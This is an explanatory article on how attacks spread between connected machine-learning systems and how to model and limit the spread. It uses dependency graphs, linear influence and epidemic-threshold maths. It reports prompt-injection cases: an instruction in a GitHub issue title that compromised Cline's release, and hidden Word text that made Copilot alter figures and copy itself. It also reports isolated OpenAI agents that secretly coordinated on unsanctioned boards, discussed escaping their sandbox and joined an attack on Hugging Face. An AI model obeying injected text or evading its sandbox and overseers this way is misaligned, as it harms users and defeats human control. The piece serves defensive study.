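# How attacks spread between connected machine-learning systems, and how to limit the spread

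## When one learning system depends on another

Many machine-learning systems take part of their input from other machine-learning systems. A bank's fraud detector may base an account's score partly on the scores of the accounts it trades with, and an office assistant may draft a report from a file that another assistant wrote. An attacker can harm one of these systems by altering something upstream, without touching the system itself. Research on these attacks and how to limit their spread grew out of adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to make a model err) and uses ideas from network science, epidemiology and game theory.

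On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding assistant that programmers run from the command line. For about eight hours, everyone who installed or updated the tool through its usual channel also received OpenClaw, a separate AI agent they had not asked for. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays the grith.ai blog's estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

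Cline's release process was attacked indirectly. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, traces the weakness to a bot that Cline had added in December 2025 to sort incoming reports on GitHub, where it keeps its code. The bot passed each report to Claude, Anthropic's language model, and let the model run commands on the machine that hosted the bot. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and so put instructions in front of the model. The bot's official permissions were limited to reading the code and writing on the reports. But it shared a cache (a store of temporary files) with the nightly process that built and published new releases. An attacker who took over the bot could leave altered files in the cache. The release process would load them, allowing the attacker to run commands where the publishing credentials were held.

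Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, but the company acted only after he made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the bot within half an hour and began replacing credentials, but it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one working. Eight days later, somebody used the exposed credential. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) says that person obtained it through a single public report with instructions for the model in its title. Daniel Atherton, the editor of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, writes only that an unknown actor "reportedly" took this route. The damage was small, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program and, according to Rizwan, nobody accessed any user data.

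### The basic vocabulary

A *node* is one component of a network: a data point, a model, an agent or an organisation. Cline's report-sorting bot is a node, and so is its release process. A *link* is a channel through which one node's output affects another node, such as the shared cache here. The *dependency graph* is the map of all the nodes and links. A complete one includes channels that nobody intended, such as that cache.

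*Topology* means the pattern of links in a network. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that pass from one AI agent to the next, compares two topologies for a team of six agents. In one, the agent that starts the spread can message all five others. In the other, it can message only one agent, which can message the rest. A *hub* is a node with many more links than most others, such as a social-media account with a million followers or a file that every agent in a team opens.

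The *entry node* is the node that the attacker controls or alters first, and the *target node* is the one whose outcome the attacker wants to change. At Cline, if the reported route is right, the bot was the entry node and the release process was the target node. *Spillover* is the effect that a change at one node has on the outcome at another. For example, a fraudster who hijacks the account of a shop's best customer can raise the shop's own fraud score.

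Attacks also differ in how the attacker's material gets in. In an *evasion attack*, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, as when a spammer respells a word so that the filter misses it. In a *poisoning attack*, the attacker alters the data or updates from which a model learns, for instance by marking hundreds of spam messages as legitimate so that the next version of the filter lets them through. *Prompt injection* hides instructions in content that a language model reads as data, such as the title of that GitHub report. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI classes it as social engineering, in which someone other than the user or the AI misleads the model through content that enters the conversation.

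The US standards agency NIST catalogues attacks on machine-learning systems in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). According to the OECD's summary, it lists evasion and poisoning under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI. In a network, one attack can fall into more than one of these categories. For example, an attacker could inject a prompt into an agent whose output later becomes another model's training data, which would poison the second model.

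### Four kinds of network

A *graph neural network* is a classifier that labels a node using the node's own features and those of its neighbours. To sort scientific papers by field, for example, it uses the words in each paper and in the papers linked to it by citations. In the first round of computation, each node combines its description with its neighbours' descriptions. In the second, it does the same with the updated descriptions, so a paper's label then depends on papers two citations away. Another approach, *collective classification*, guesses a label for every node and then revises each guess based on the neighbouring guesses until the labels stop changing.

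Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, distinguish direct from indirect attacks on classifiers that label the nodes of a graph. In a direct attack, the attacker alters the target node or its links, for example by rewriting a website or buying followers. In an indirect attack, the attacker alters only other nodes, perhaps by hijacking the accounts of the target's friends or setting up a farm of spam pages. They also point out that evasion and poisoning are hard to separate here, because the classifier commonly trains on the whole graph, including unlabelled nodes, so altering a node also alters the training data. Retraining can restore the correct prediction, so a realistic attack has to survive retraining.

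Joint training links systems differently, through the updates they share. Suppose several hospitals want to train one diagnostic model but may not share their records. Each hospital trains a copy on its own records and sends out only the resulting changes to the model's parameters. In *federated learning*, a central server acts as the hub, averaging these updates and returning the result to every hospital. In the decentralised version, there is no server, and each participant averages with its neighbours, for instance in a ring. A hospital whose own records are uncorrupted can still end up with a model that misreads scans, because another participant's update moved the average. The usual attack is poisoning, which is hard to detect because honest hospitals treat different patients, so their updates also differ.

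The standard practice on a social network is to train one classifier on past examples of good and bad posts and run it everywhere. Yu, Vorobeychik and Alfeld (2018), in *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks*, argue that this practice ignores the network. A mistake does more harm when the post would have spread far, whether the filter let through a malicious post or blocked a harmless one. And if the filter at one account misses a malicious post, the filter at the next may still catch it. Their defender can therefore set a different strictness at each account, weighing the reach of harmless content against the reach of malicious content. The attacker also faces a trade-off, because how fast a post spreads depends on its content, and the headline that draws the most attention may also be the easiest for filters to catch.

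Language-model agents are the newest and messiest case. An *agent* is a language model with tools that let it take actions, such as running a program, editing a file or sending a message. In the coding team that Papadopoulos and colleagues built, the agents take jobs from a common queue, work in the same file system and write to each other directly. Each of these is a link, and so is the memory file, where an agent leaves notes that remain after its working text is wiped. Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that in an organisation of agents only a few would face the outside world, and that the ones deeper in may hold wider permissions. An attacker who wants to influence those deeper agents has to go through other agents.

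### What a test of one component misses

Ordinary work on robustness starts by fixing what the attacker may change, such as a few pixels of an image or a handful of words in an email. The tester then searches for the worst change within that limit. The limit is hard to state for a system that takes input from other systems, because what an attacker can make those systems produce depends on how robust they are, which depends on the systems they take input from.

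Suppose a tester shows that a classifier keeps its answer when any one of its ten neighbours gives a false reading. If all ten draw their data from the same supplier, a single attack on the supplier falsifies all ten readings at once. The test result is correct, but it is little help in judging this danger because the test covered only one false reading at a time.

Something similar happened at Cline. A review of the release process alone would have found no text from strangers in its instructions. The bot had a serious flaw, and Rizwan now writes that letting a language model run commands while it reads untrusted text amounts to giving every GitHub user that access. But the bot's narrow permissions would have made the flaw seem minor to anyone who reviewed only the bot. To see what an attacker could do with it, somebody had to follow the cache from one process to the other, as Khan did.

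A connected system can also be more robust than its parts appear on their own. Zügner and colleagues raise the possibility that blending makes a classifier more robust because the honest neighbours may outweigh a false one, though they allow that the network may equally spread the false one's effect further. Filters in series can have a similar advantage. A filter that misses one malicious post in five looks poor on its own, but it may be adequate if most posts have to pass three different filters before they reach anyone important. This works only if the filters make different mistakes. Three copies of the same classifier would all miss the same post, which is one reason for Yu and colleagues to let the filters differ.

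### The defender moves first

A filter stays in place for a while, so an attacker can probe it before choosing what to send. Game theorists model this order of play as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a course of action and the other sees it and responds. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who in 1934 described markets in which one firm sets its output first and its rival adjusts.

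Yu and colleagues model the defender as the leader, who sets the strictness of every filter, and the attacker as the follower, who knows these settings and how content tends to travel along each link. The attacker chooses which account to start from and rewrites the post, within a limit on how much it can change, so that no filter flags it. If no such rewrite exists, the attacker sends the original and risks having it flagged. A sensible defender anticipates this response and chooses the settings that give the best result after the attacker has adapted to them. Settings that would have stopped a past attack may do badly by this standard, because the past attacker had not seen them.

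For example, in March 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, reported that hidden text in a Word document could make Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, quietly halve the figures in a financial report. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, a product change in early April blocked his original wording but not a reworded version. Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model on 14 July, and by the next day Måløy had a working attack again. Each fix addressed the attack Microsoft already knew about. Microsoft cites a strategy of blocking malicious instructions at several points and advises customers to review Copilot's output, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*.

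Assuming that the attacker sees everything is cautious. Real attackers often have to guess, and a defender who plans for an all-knowing opponent may spend money defending against attacks that nobody would have found. The model must also specify what the attacker wants, which can be difficult. The person who altered Cline's release could have published anything under the company's name, and used that access to install a harmless program. It isn't obvious what a defender should have assumed that person was trying to maximise.

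### Influence that fades and content that copies itself

How far an attack spreads depends heavily on what the connected systems send each other. In some networks, each node's output is the plain average of ten neighbours' outputs. An attacker who shifts one neighbour's output by ten points then shifts the node's output by one point. The output of a node one step further on shifts by a tenth of a point, unless the change reaches it by several routes. The effect therefore weakens with distance. Graph neural networks and joint training mostly behave this way, though an attacker in joint training can sustain the effect by sending a new update in every round.

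Måløy's document worked differently because, besides the instruction to change the figures, it contained one telling Copilot to copy the hidden text into the new report. Any document that someone then drafted from that report with Copilot's help could also carry the text, which does not weaken as it spreads. Each further copy requires another round of drafting or editing in which Copilot reads an infected file. But iTnews notes that the user need not attach that file, because Copilot can find it on its own while searching the user's storage for relevant material.

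This is a *self-replicating prompt injection*, which also makes the agent copy the injection into its own outputs. OpenAI has found others with an automated system that searches for attacks. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one in which an agent answered an email and appended the entire original message, including the hidden instructions. OpenAI's published examples show a single agent making a copy in a simulation, but they don't show a chain of infections.

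The copying can happen in more than one way. When agents share a memory that stores incoming text word for word, the text is copied even if no agent adopts the ideas in it. Social network users also copy posts whole when they share them. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly study another route, in which an agent adopts an idea and then urges other agents to adopt it in ordinary messages. They judge the risk to be "real but currently limited".

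A system that passes on labels rather than scores can restore an attack's fading influence to full strength. If a shift of one point is enough to flip a node's label from "honest" to "fraudulent", the next node receives a label as wrong as if the attacker had written it. Collective classification has this weakness, and so does any chain of systems in which each one passes the next a yes or a no.

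Distance protects a target against influence that fades, so it makes sense for defenders to look hardest at the target's near neighbours. Distance only delays text that copies itself, so for that kind of attack it makes sense to track how many further nodes each compromised node goes on to compromise, much as epidemiologists do with a disease. If an altered neighbour is corrected, a graph classifier's next prediction can recover, provided that nobody has retrained the classifier on the altered data in the meantime. In Måløy's demonstration, the chain kept going after the original file was gone, and stopping it would have required finding every copy.

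## Mapping the dependencies and calculating how far an attack reaches

To work out how far an attack could spread, a defender first needs the dependency graph. Engineers' design diagrams are a poor substitute because they usually show only the channels the engineers meant to create. Cline's engineers, for example, had no reason to draw a line from the bot that sorted reports to the process that published releases.

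### Listing the nodes and links

A more reliable method starts by listing the places that can store information, such as files, databases, caches, queues and any tool that keeps data between uses. For each place, the defender lists every node that can change it and every node that reads it. If node A can change something that node B reads, there is a link from A to B. At Cline, this rule would have revealed the link through the shared cache.

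Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. One reads the invoices, another checks them against orders, and a third sends the money. The company's diagram shows them as a chain, with the check in the middle, but all three look up bank details in the same notes file, and the agent that reads invoices can edit it. A malicious invoice could make that agent change the bank details, which would redirect the payment without going through the checking agent. Shared tools can also create weaker links. For example, a search tool that ranks documents by how often agents have opened them lets each agent slightly influence what the others read.

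The list should include everything a node has permission to change, even if it never does so in normal use, because an attacker who controls the node could use any of those permissions. The defender can test the finished map by putting a harmless, unique phrase in one node's output and searching for it everywhere else. If the phrase turns up where the map shows no route for it, the map is missing a link, but a failed search doesn't rule out a missing link, since an agent may have paraphrased the phrase.

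A dependency map can be badly wrong even when the systems on it were meant to have no links. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated in most training and evaluation, although it lets some delegate work to others. In July 2026 it ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking ability, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in about five days. Some 700 of them joined the attack. METR also found that the same agents had set up a different board about five hours earlier.

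Agents also communicated outside the company, posting 18,000 messages to a public German wiki over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own. They used 3,700 different names, which need not mean 3,700 agents, but the researchers who found the posts had only the names to work from. METR had far better access, but its data missed a small part of the communication, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report. In September, an OpenAI spokesperson said that reviewing all the cases would take months, according to DT Next. A full map of which agents could reach which others that summer may therefore not exist yet.

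### A shared cause that no link shows

Nodes can also fail together without exchanging anything. If five agents are built on the same trained model (their base model), a sentence that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of obeying a malicious instruction. All five will obey it once in 100,000 attempts if they fail independently, but once in ten if they always fail together. Both cases average 0.5 failures per attempt, so a test that reports only the average won't show whether the agents fail together.

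Because tracing messages will not reveal this danger, the defender has to record, alongside the graph, which nodes share a base model, supplier, training data or standing instructions, and then ask what happens if all the nodes in a group fail at once.

The OpenAI case is weak evidence that copies of one model tend to go wrong in the same way. Greenblatt (2026), a co-author of METR's report, writes in a summary under the same title that the attack mainly involved one internal model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. But the agents also faced the same kind of test in the same surroundings, and many had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, so it's hard to say how much the shared model contributed.

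### Influence that fades: the linear model

Once there is a map, the simplest calculation treats an attack as a disturbance that weakens at every step. Let A be a table (a matrix) with one row and one column for each node. The entry in row i and column j is 1 if node j's output feeds into node i, and 0 otherwise. Let b list the shocks that the attacker applies directly, let x list the total change at each node, and let d be the fraction of a neighbour's change that a node picks up. Each node's change is then its own shock plus d times the sum of its neighbours' changes:

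x = b + dAx

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − dA)x = b, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The solution is therefore

x = (I − dA)⁻¹b

The inverse is easier to understand as a sum, I + dA + d²A² + d³A³ and so on. The entry in row i and column j of Aᵏ counts the routes of k steps from node j to node i, including routes that double back. A shock at node j reaches node i once along every route and shrinks to d times its size at each step. Column j of the inverse therefore gives the effect of a unit shock at node j on every node. Row i shows how exposed node i is to a shock at each node.

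This works only if d is less than 1/λ₁, where λ₁ is the spectral radius of A. This radius is roughly the factor by which the number of routes grows with each extra step. In a ring, every node has two neighbours, so the number of routes doubles with each step and λ₁ is 2. If d is more than 0.5, the routes multiply faster than the influence along each one shrinks, and the sum grows without limit. The formula still returns a number, but a meaningless one, such as a total effect of −5 when d = 0.6.

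The model assumes that a shock twice as large has twice the effect, that the effects of different neighbours add up, and that the links stay fixed while the disturbance settles. It also uses one value of d for every link, though a defender with better data can put a different weight in each cell of A. These assumptions suit a classifier that averages its neighbours much better than a language-model agent, which may ignore a message completely or follow it exactly.

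### Content that copies itself: the epidemic model

For self-replicating attacks, it makes more sense to treat each node as either compromised or not. In the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model from epidemiology, a compromised node compromises each neighbour with probability β in each time step and recovers with probability δ. A node that has recovered can fall again, as an agent would if someone restarted it and it opened the same infected file. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, use a version that comes to this, where pᵢ(t) is the probability that node i is compromised at time t:

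pᵢ(t+1) = 1 − [1 − (1 − δ)pᵢ(t)] × ∏ⱼ(1 − βAᵢⱼpⱼ(t))

The square bracket is the probability that node i is not still compromised from the previous step, and the product is the probability that none of its neighbours compromises it in the current step.

Early in an attack all these probabilities are small, so their products are negligible and the rule reduces to p(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]p(t). Repeating it multiplies the attack by up to 1 − δ + βλ₁ in each step. The attack dies out if that factor is below 1, which is the same as

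β/δ < 1/λ₁

The left side is the transmission rate divided by the recovery rate, so cleaning up compromised nodes twice as fast helps as much as halving the transmission rate. The right side is the *epidemic threshold*, which depends only on the network. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends this result to many other models of spread, including some with vaccination or temporary immunity. In each, the network affects the threshold only through λ₁, which is multiplied by a constant that differs from model to model.

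Hoang and Nguyen assume that every link transmits with the same probability, that every node recovers at the same rate, and that links run both ways and never change. They also treat the states of different nodes as independent, which is false in any real outbreak because an infected node is likely to have infected its neighbours.

Epidemiologists often summarise a disease by its *reproduction number*, which here means the average number of further nodes that one compromised node compromises. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié point out in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that this number is easy to define when everyone mixes with everyone, but that on a network it can differ for every node. Suppose a hub has four neighbours with no other links, and β is 0.3. The hub compromises 1.2 neighbours on average, but each neighbour has only a 0.3 chance of passing the attack back. Over these two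 steps, the expected number of compromised nodes is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is a factor of 0.6 per step. This factor equals β times λ₁, which is 2 for this network, and it is the nearest thing to a reproduction number for the network as a whole.

Draief and colleagues study a variant in which a compromised node makes one attempt on each neighbour and then drops out for good because someone patches or disconnects it. An attack can reach a node only along some route from the entry node, so the sum of the probabilities of all the routes is at least the true chance of reaching it, and usually more. This sum is the linear model again, with β in place of d. They conclude that (I − βA)⁻¹ gives an upper limit on the expected number of nodes that are ever compromised. The limit becomes infinite when β reaches 1/λ₁, and *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) uses this fact to explain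 why the threshold lies where it does.

### Two networks with the same threshold

A five-node star and a five-node ring both have a spectral radius of 2 and so an epidemic threshold of 0.5. In the star, a hub links to four leaves, which have no other links. In the ring, each node has two neighbours.

With d = 0.3, a unit shock to the hub of the star changes each leaf by 0.3 times the hub's change. The hub changes by 1 plus 0.3 times the sum of the four leaves' changes, or 1 plus 0.36 times its own change. The hub's change is therefore 1/0.64, or about 1.56, each leaf's is about 0.47, and the total change across the star is 3.44. A unit shock to a leaf has to pass through the hub to reach the other leaves, and the total is only 2.03. In the ring, the total is 1 plus 0.6 times itself, which gives 2.5 wherever the shock lands.

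| Entry node | Total effect, d = 0.3 | Total effect, d = 0.45 | Expected nodes compromised, β = 0.3, one attempt per link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of the star | 3.44 | 14.7 | 2.20 |
| Leaf of the star | 2.03 | 7.6 | 1.57 |
| Any node of the ring | 2.50 | 10.0 | 1.84 |

The last column gives exact values for the variant that Draief and colleagues study. All three are well below the linear model's totals for d = 0.3, because the linear model counts influence that returns to a node already hit, even though a node can be compromised only once. At d = 0.45, close to the limit of 0.5, most of the total comes from this repeat counting.

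The two networks have the same threshold, but an attack can do more damage in one than in the other. An attacker who can choose the entry node does over a third more damage in the star than in the ring. If the attacker lands on a random node, the ring is slightly worse, with average total damage of 2.5 against 2.31 in the star. The ring is also worse if a common cause hits all five nodes at once, with total damage of 12.5 against 11.6.

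The gap between starting at the hub and starting at a leaf can be much wider in a larger star. With 10,000 leaves, λ₁ is 100, so in the one-attempt variant the threshold for β is 0.01. Suppose β is 0.005, half the threshold. The attack dies out, but if it starts at the hub, it still compromises 51 nodes on average, counting the hub. The average is only 1.25 if it starts at a leaf.

Leaving a hub off the map distorts the calculation even more. On OpenAI's intended map, the 1,200 agents had no links, so λ₁ was 0 and an attack could not have kept spreading between them at any transmission rate. If each agent could read and write on one board, the true map was closer to a star with 1,200 leaves, which has a λ₁ of about 35 and an SIS threshold of about 0.03.

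A single figure for a whole network can also hide differences between its parts. Hoang and Nguyen divided a network of recorded contacts between residents of Haslemere, England, into eight communities. The threshold was about 0.16 for the whole network, while the lowest for any single community was about 0.20. At a ratio of 0.18, the model predicts that an infection would die out in each isolated community but persist in the connected town. A company could therefore test eight departments separately, find that an attack would die out in each, and still be vulnerable to one that persists across the whole company. Hoang and Nguyen had also removed some of the contacts of the best-connected residents, which can only raise a threshold. Their simulations agree with the theory, but both use the same equations, so the agreement checks the arithmetic more than the model.

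### Finding the worst entry node

If the attacker can apply one shock of fixed size, the worst entry node is the one with the largest column sum in (I − dA)⁻¹. The attacker may be able to reach only the few nodes that face the outside world, in which case the defender needs to compare only their columns. Damage may also be more serious at some nodes than at others. In the supplier example, a change at the agent that sends money does more harm than the same change at the agent that reads invoices, so the defender would weight each entry by how harmful a change at that node would be before adding up the column. If only one target matters, the defender needs only that node's row, and the largest entry among the nodes that the attacker can reach shows where to expect the attack.

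A node can also be dangerous because it passes on attacks that begin elsewhere. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, study people whose effort depends on the efforts of their contacts, as in a network of criminals. They define the *key player* as the person whose removal would reduce total activity the most. When links run both ways, they square each node's column sum in the inverse and divide by the node's diagonal entry, and the key player is the node with the largest result. For the hub of the five-node star, this gives 3.44² / 1.56, or about 7.56. That is how much the total falls when the hub is removed. With one unit shock at every node, the total is 11.56 with the hub and 4 without it, since the remaining nodes can no longer affect one another. When some links run only one way, the column sum times the row sum replaces the square.

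The key player is not always the node with the largest column sum. Ballester and colleagues give an example with eleven nodes, in which node 1 bridges two tight groups of five and node 2, in one of the groups, has more direct links. When d is 0.1, node 2 has the largest column sum and is also the key player. When d is 0.2, just under the limit of 0.213 for that network, node 2 still has a larger column sum than node 1, 9.17 against 8.33, but removing node 1 lowers the total more, by 41.67 against 40.33. The difference is small and depends on d, which a defender may know only roughly, so it would be sensible to guard both nodes.

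An attacker may also enter at several nodes at once. In the linear model the effects add up, so the worst three entry nodes are the three with the largest column sums. Adding the effects fails when a node can be compromised only once, because different entry nodes may reach some of the same nodes. Suppose two large hubs are each certain to compromise the same ten nodes, while a smaller hub would compromise four others. Entering at the two large hubs compromises 12 nodes, counting the hubs, while entering at one large hub and the smaller one compromises 16.

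In *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003) study this problem for a marketer who can give free samples to a fixed number of people and hopes they will persuade their friends. In one of their models, the *independent cascade*, each newly persuaded person gets one chance to persuade each friend, and the probability of success depends on the pair. Finding the best set of people is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time, so they use a greedy method. It first picks the person with the widest expected reach, then repeatedly adds the person who would increase that reach the most, until the samples run out.

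"Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network" proves that a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the person who increases the reach most, achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reach, minus a small error because simulations have to estimate the reach. The proof depends on diminishing returns, meaning that adding a person to a larger set never increases the reach by more than adding the same person to a smaller set within it. Suppose a marketer has k free samples to give out. Adding all k people in the best set would close the whole gap between the current reach and the best one, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy method picks someone at least as good, so each pick leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k picks, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

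The guarantee gives a defender an upper limit on how far the worst attack can spread on average. If the greedy method finds three entry nodes that lead to an average of 100 compromised nodes, no other three can lead to an average of more than about 158. When Kempe and colleagues tried the method on large networks of scientific collaborators, it also did better than choosing the best-connected people.

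### Where the models mislead

The 63% guarantee disappears if each node falls only when a fixed share of its neighbours, such as half, has fallen. Kempe and colleagues show that no efficient method can then guarantee any useful fraction of the worst case, unless a class of problems believed to be hard turns out to be easy. Any system that decides by vote works this way. If five agents decide by majority, an attacker must compromise three to change the decision. A greedy search would find no gain from compromising the first agent and might report that the system is safe. The linear model also does badly here because it predicts a small effect from every small change and misses the point at which the decision flips. Ballester and colleagues note that when influence is not linear, their formula is only a first approximation around the current state.

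The epidemic threshold can be inaccurate even when the map is perfect. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, call 1/λ₁ a first-order approximation and trace its error to the assumption that neighbours are independent. For a long ring, it gives a threshold of 0.5, while a better approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours together gives 1. Timár, Ward and Simon (2026), in *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks*, give the true value as about 1.649. The simple formula underestimates the threshold here because many of a compromised node's attempts reach neighbours that are already compromised. A defender who stays below the formula's value is therefore safe but may overspend. In the one-attempt variant, Draief and colleagues find that a ring has no threshold for β below 1. Even when β is 0.9, an attack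 on a very long ring compromises only 19 nodes on average.

How long an infection lasts also depends on how nodes reinfect each other. *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks* (2018) compares three versions of the SIS rules on a star network. In the standard version, the infection's duration grows exponentially with the number of leaves. In another, the leaves' chance of reinfecting the hub is the same however many of them are infected, and the duration grows only logarithmically. In the third, the duration stays finite however large the star becomes. A defender would need to know which of these rules the agents resemble.

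A map can also show routes that never existed if it merges links that were active at different times. If agent A reads agent B's notes on Monday, and B reads agent C's notes on Tuesday, nothing that C wrote can have reached A, but a map that merges the week's logs would show a route from C to A. *Infection propagator approach to compute epidemic thresholds on temporal networks* (2015) finds that merging contacts creates such false routes, and that on records from a school the threshold estimate becomes less accurate as the merged period gets longer. *Temporal interactions facilitate endemicity in the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic model* (2016) reports that the threshold is lower, and infection therefore more likely, when the network changes more slowly relative to the spread.

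Attackers and defenders can also change the links on purpose. Ballester and colleagues derive their version of the linear model from people's choices, with each person responding as well as possible to what the others do, so d reflects the incentives people had when it was measured. A new defence can change those incentives, and some people may leave the network altogether. In the OpenAI case, one agent became a new hub while the attack was being prepared, so a map from the week before would not have singled it out. METR estimates that, while active, this agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

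The epidemic equations fit small networks poorly because chance has a large effect when there are few agents. Above the threshold, the equations predict that an infection will last for ever. Overton, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Approximating quasi-stationary behaviour in network-based SIS dynamics*, point out that the random process the equations approximate has no such lasting state, although it can look stable for a while. Suppose two agents read each other's messages, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.2. The ratio β/δ is 1.5, above the threshold of 1, so the equations predict that each agent will be compromised about 42% of the time, for ever. In the exact calculation, an attack that starts at one agent dies out after about 12 steps on average, because sooner or later both agents are clean at the same moment.

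*Epidemic Processes over Time-Varying Networks* (2016) compares the equations with exact calculations on lines, stars and complete networks, and notes that such approximations are typically less accurate when there are few nodes. Small networks don't need the approximation, though, because an ordinary computer can follow every possible state. Ten agents, each either compromised or clean, have 1,024 possible states.

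## Finding the weak points of a classifier that reads its neighbours

With a graph neural network, a defender can calculate the linear model's weights from the map of links and the classifier's parameters. The defender can then work out which neighbours could flip a node's label and how large a change that would take.

### How a change travels through the layers

The standard example is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016) introduced. Let H⁽⁰⁾ be a table with one row of features for each node, such as the words in a scientific paper. Each layer turns one table into the next:

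H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(S H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

S is a table of fixed weights. Its entry for nodes v and u is 1/√(dᵥdᵤ) if the two are neighbours or the same node, and 0 otherwise. dᵥ is the number of links v has, plus one because the network treats every node as its own neighbour. Multiplying by S mixes each node's row with its neighbours' rows. W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights the network learns in training. The function σ usually replaces negative numbers with zero in the middle layers, and in the last layer it turns each row into class probabilities.

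Each layer brings in information from one link further away, so in a network of k layers, any node within k links can directly affect a node's label. If every node has ten neighbours and no routes overlap, that means 100 other nodes with two layers and 910 with three. A node further away can affect the label only through training, by changing the weights W.

Suppose a target and its three neighbours each have three links. Every weight is then 1/4, so the layer takes a plain average of the four scores. For simplicity, this example leaves out W and σ and treats a positive score as "honest" and a negative one as "fraudulent". The target's own score is 0.4 and its neighbours' scores are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4. The average is 0.4, so the classifier labels the target honest. If an attacker changes the 0.6 to −1.4, the average falls to −0.1 and the label changes to fraudulent, even though the target's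 own score is still 0.4.

### How the number of neighbours matters

The attacker moved one score by 2 points, which moved the average of the four scores by only half a point. If ten scores had averaged 0.4, the same change would have lowered the average to 0.2 and the label would not have changed. To flip the label by changing one of n equally weighted scores, the attacker must move that score by more than n times the average, which is 1.6 points for four scores and 4 points for ten. Extra neighbours therefore protect a node only if something limits how far an attacker can move a score. They also help little if the average was already close to zero. With four scores averaging 0.1, moving one of them by just over 0.4 is enough to flip the label.

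In a GCN, the weight also depends on how many links the neighbour has. For the same target, with d = 4, a neighbour with no other links has d = 2 and a weight of 1/√8, or about 0.35, while a hub with 99 links has d = 100 and a weight of 0.05. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, prove for a one-layer network that targets with few links are easier to flip, and that an attacking node has more influence on a given target if it has few links itself. Their proof assumes that most neighbours belong to the same class, and they warn that the result may not hold in networks where they don't.

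A hub can therefore be the most damaging entry node for the network as a whole but a poor one for flipping any particular label. Suppose the hub's 99 neighbours have no other links. Each gives the hub a weight of about 0.07, so the hub's total influence on them is about 7, far more than the total influence of any neighbour. But a change of 2 points at the hub moves each neighbour's score by only 0.14. If those scores all start at 0.4, no neighbour's label flips.

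### What the attacker can choose

An attacker can choose what to alter, as well as whether to alter the target or only other nodes. A spammer might change the words in a profile (a feature), follow new accounts (links) or open fake accounts (new nodes). In the averaging example, two fake accounts that each link to the target and score −1 would lower the average to −0.4/6, or about −0.07. This would flip the label without changing any existing score.

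Researchers also vary what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters and the labels. In a *grey-box* attack, the attacker has the training data and can use it to train a *surrogate*, a stand-in that behaves much like the real classifier. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels, though studies differ on whether the attacker may see the classifier's predictions.

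Zügner and colleagues write the attacker's search as an optimisation problem. Let G be the original graph, G′ the altered one, c₀ the target's original class and Z_c the probability that the classifier gives to class c for the target. The attacker looks for the G′ that maximises

max over c ≠ c₀ of [ln Z_c(G′) − ln Z_c₀(G′)]

while making at most Δ changes, all of them involving nodes that the attacker controls. Δ is the *budget*. If the original class has a probability of 0.7 and the runner-up has 0.2, the expression starts at about −1.25. The label flips once it rises above zero.

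For a poisoning attack, evaluating even one candidate G′ exactly requires training a new network. There are also far too many candidates to try. In a citation network of 2,708 papers, there are over a quadrillion ways to make five changes to one paper's links. Practical attacks therefore use approximations, and a defender who runs one learns only that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage that attack caused.

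A limit on the number of changes can still allow changes that would look odd to anyone who checked. So Zügner and colleagues also require the altered graph to have a similar distribution of links per node to the original, and they add a word to a node only if it plausibly occurs alongside the words already there.

### Nettack and attacks from a distance

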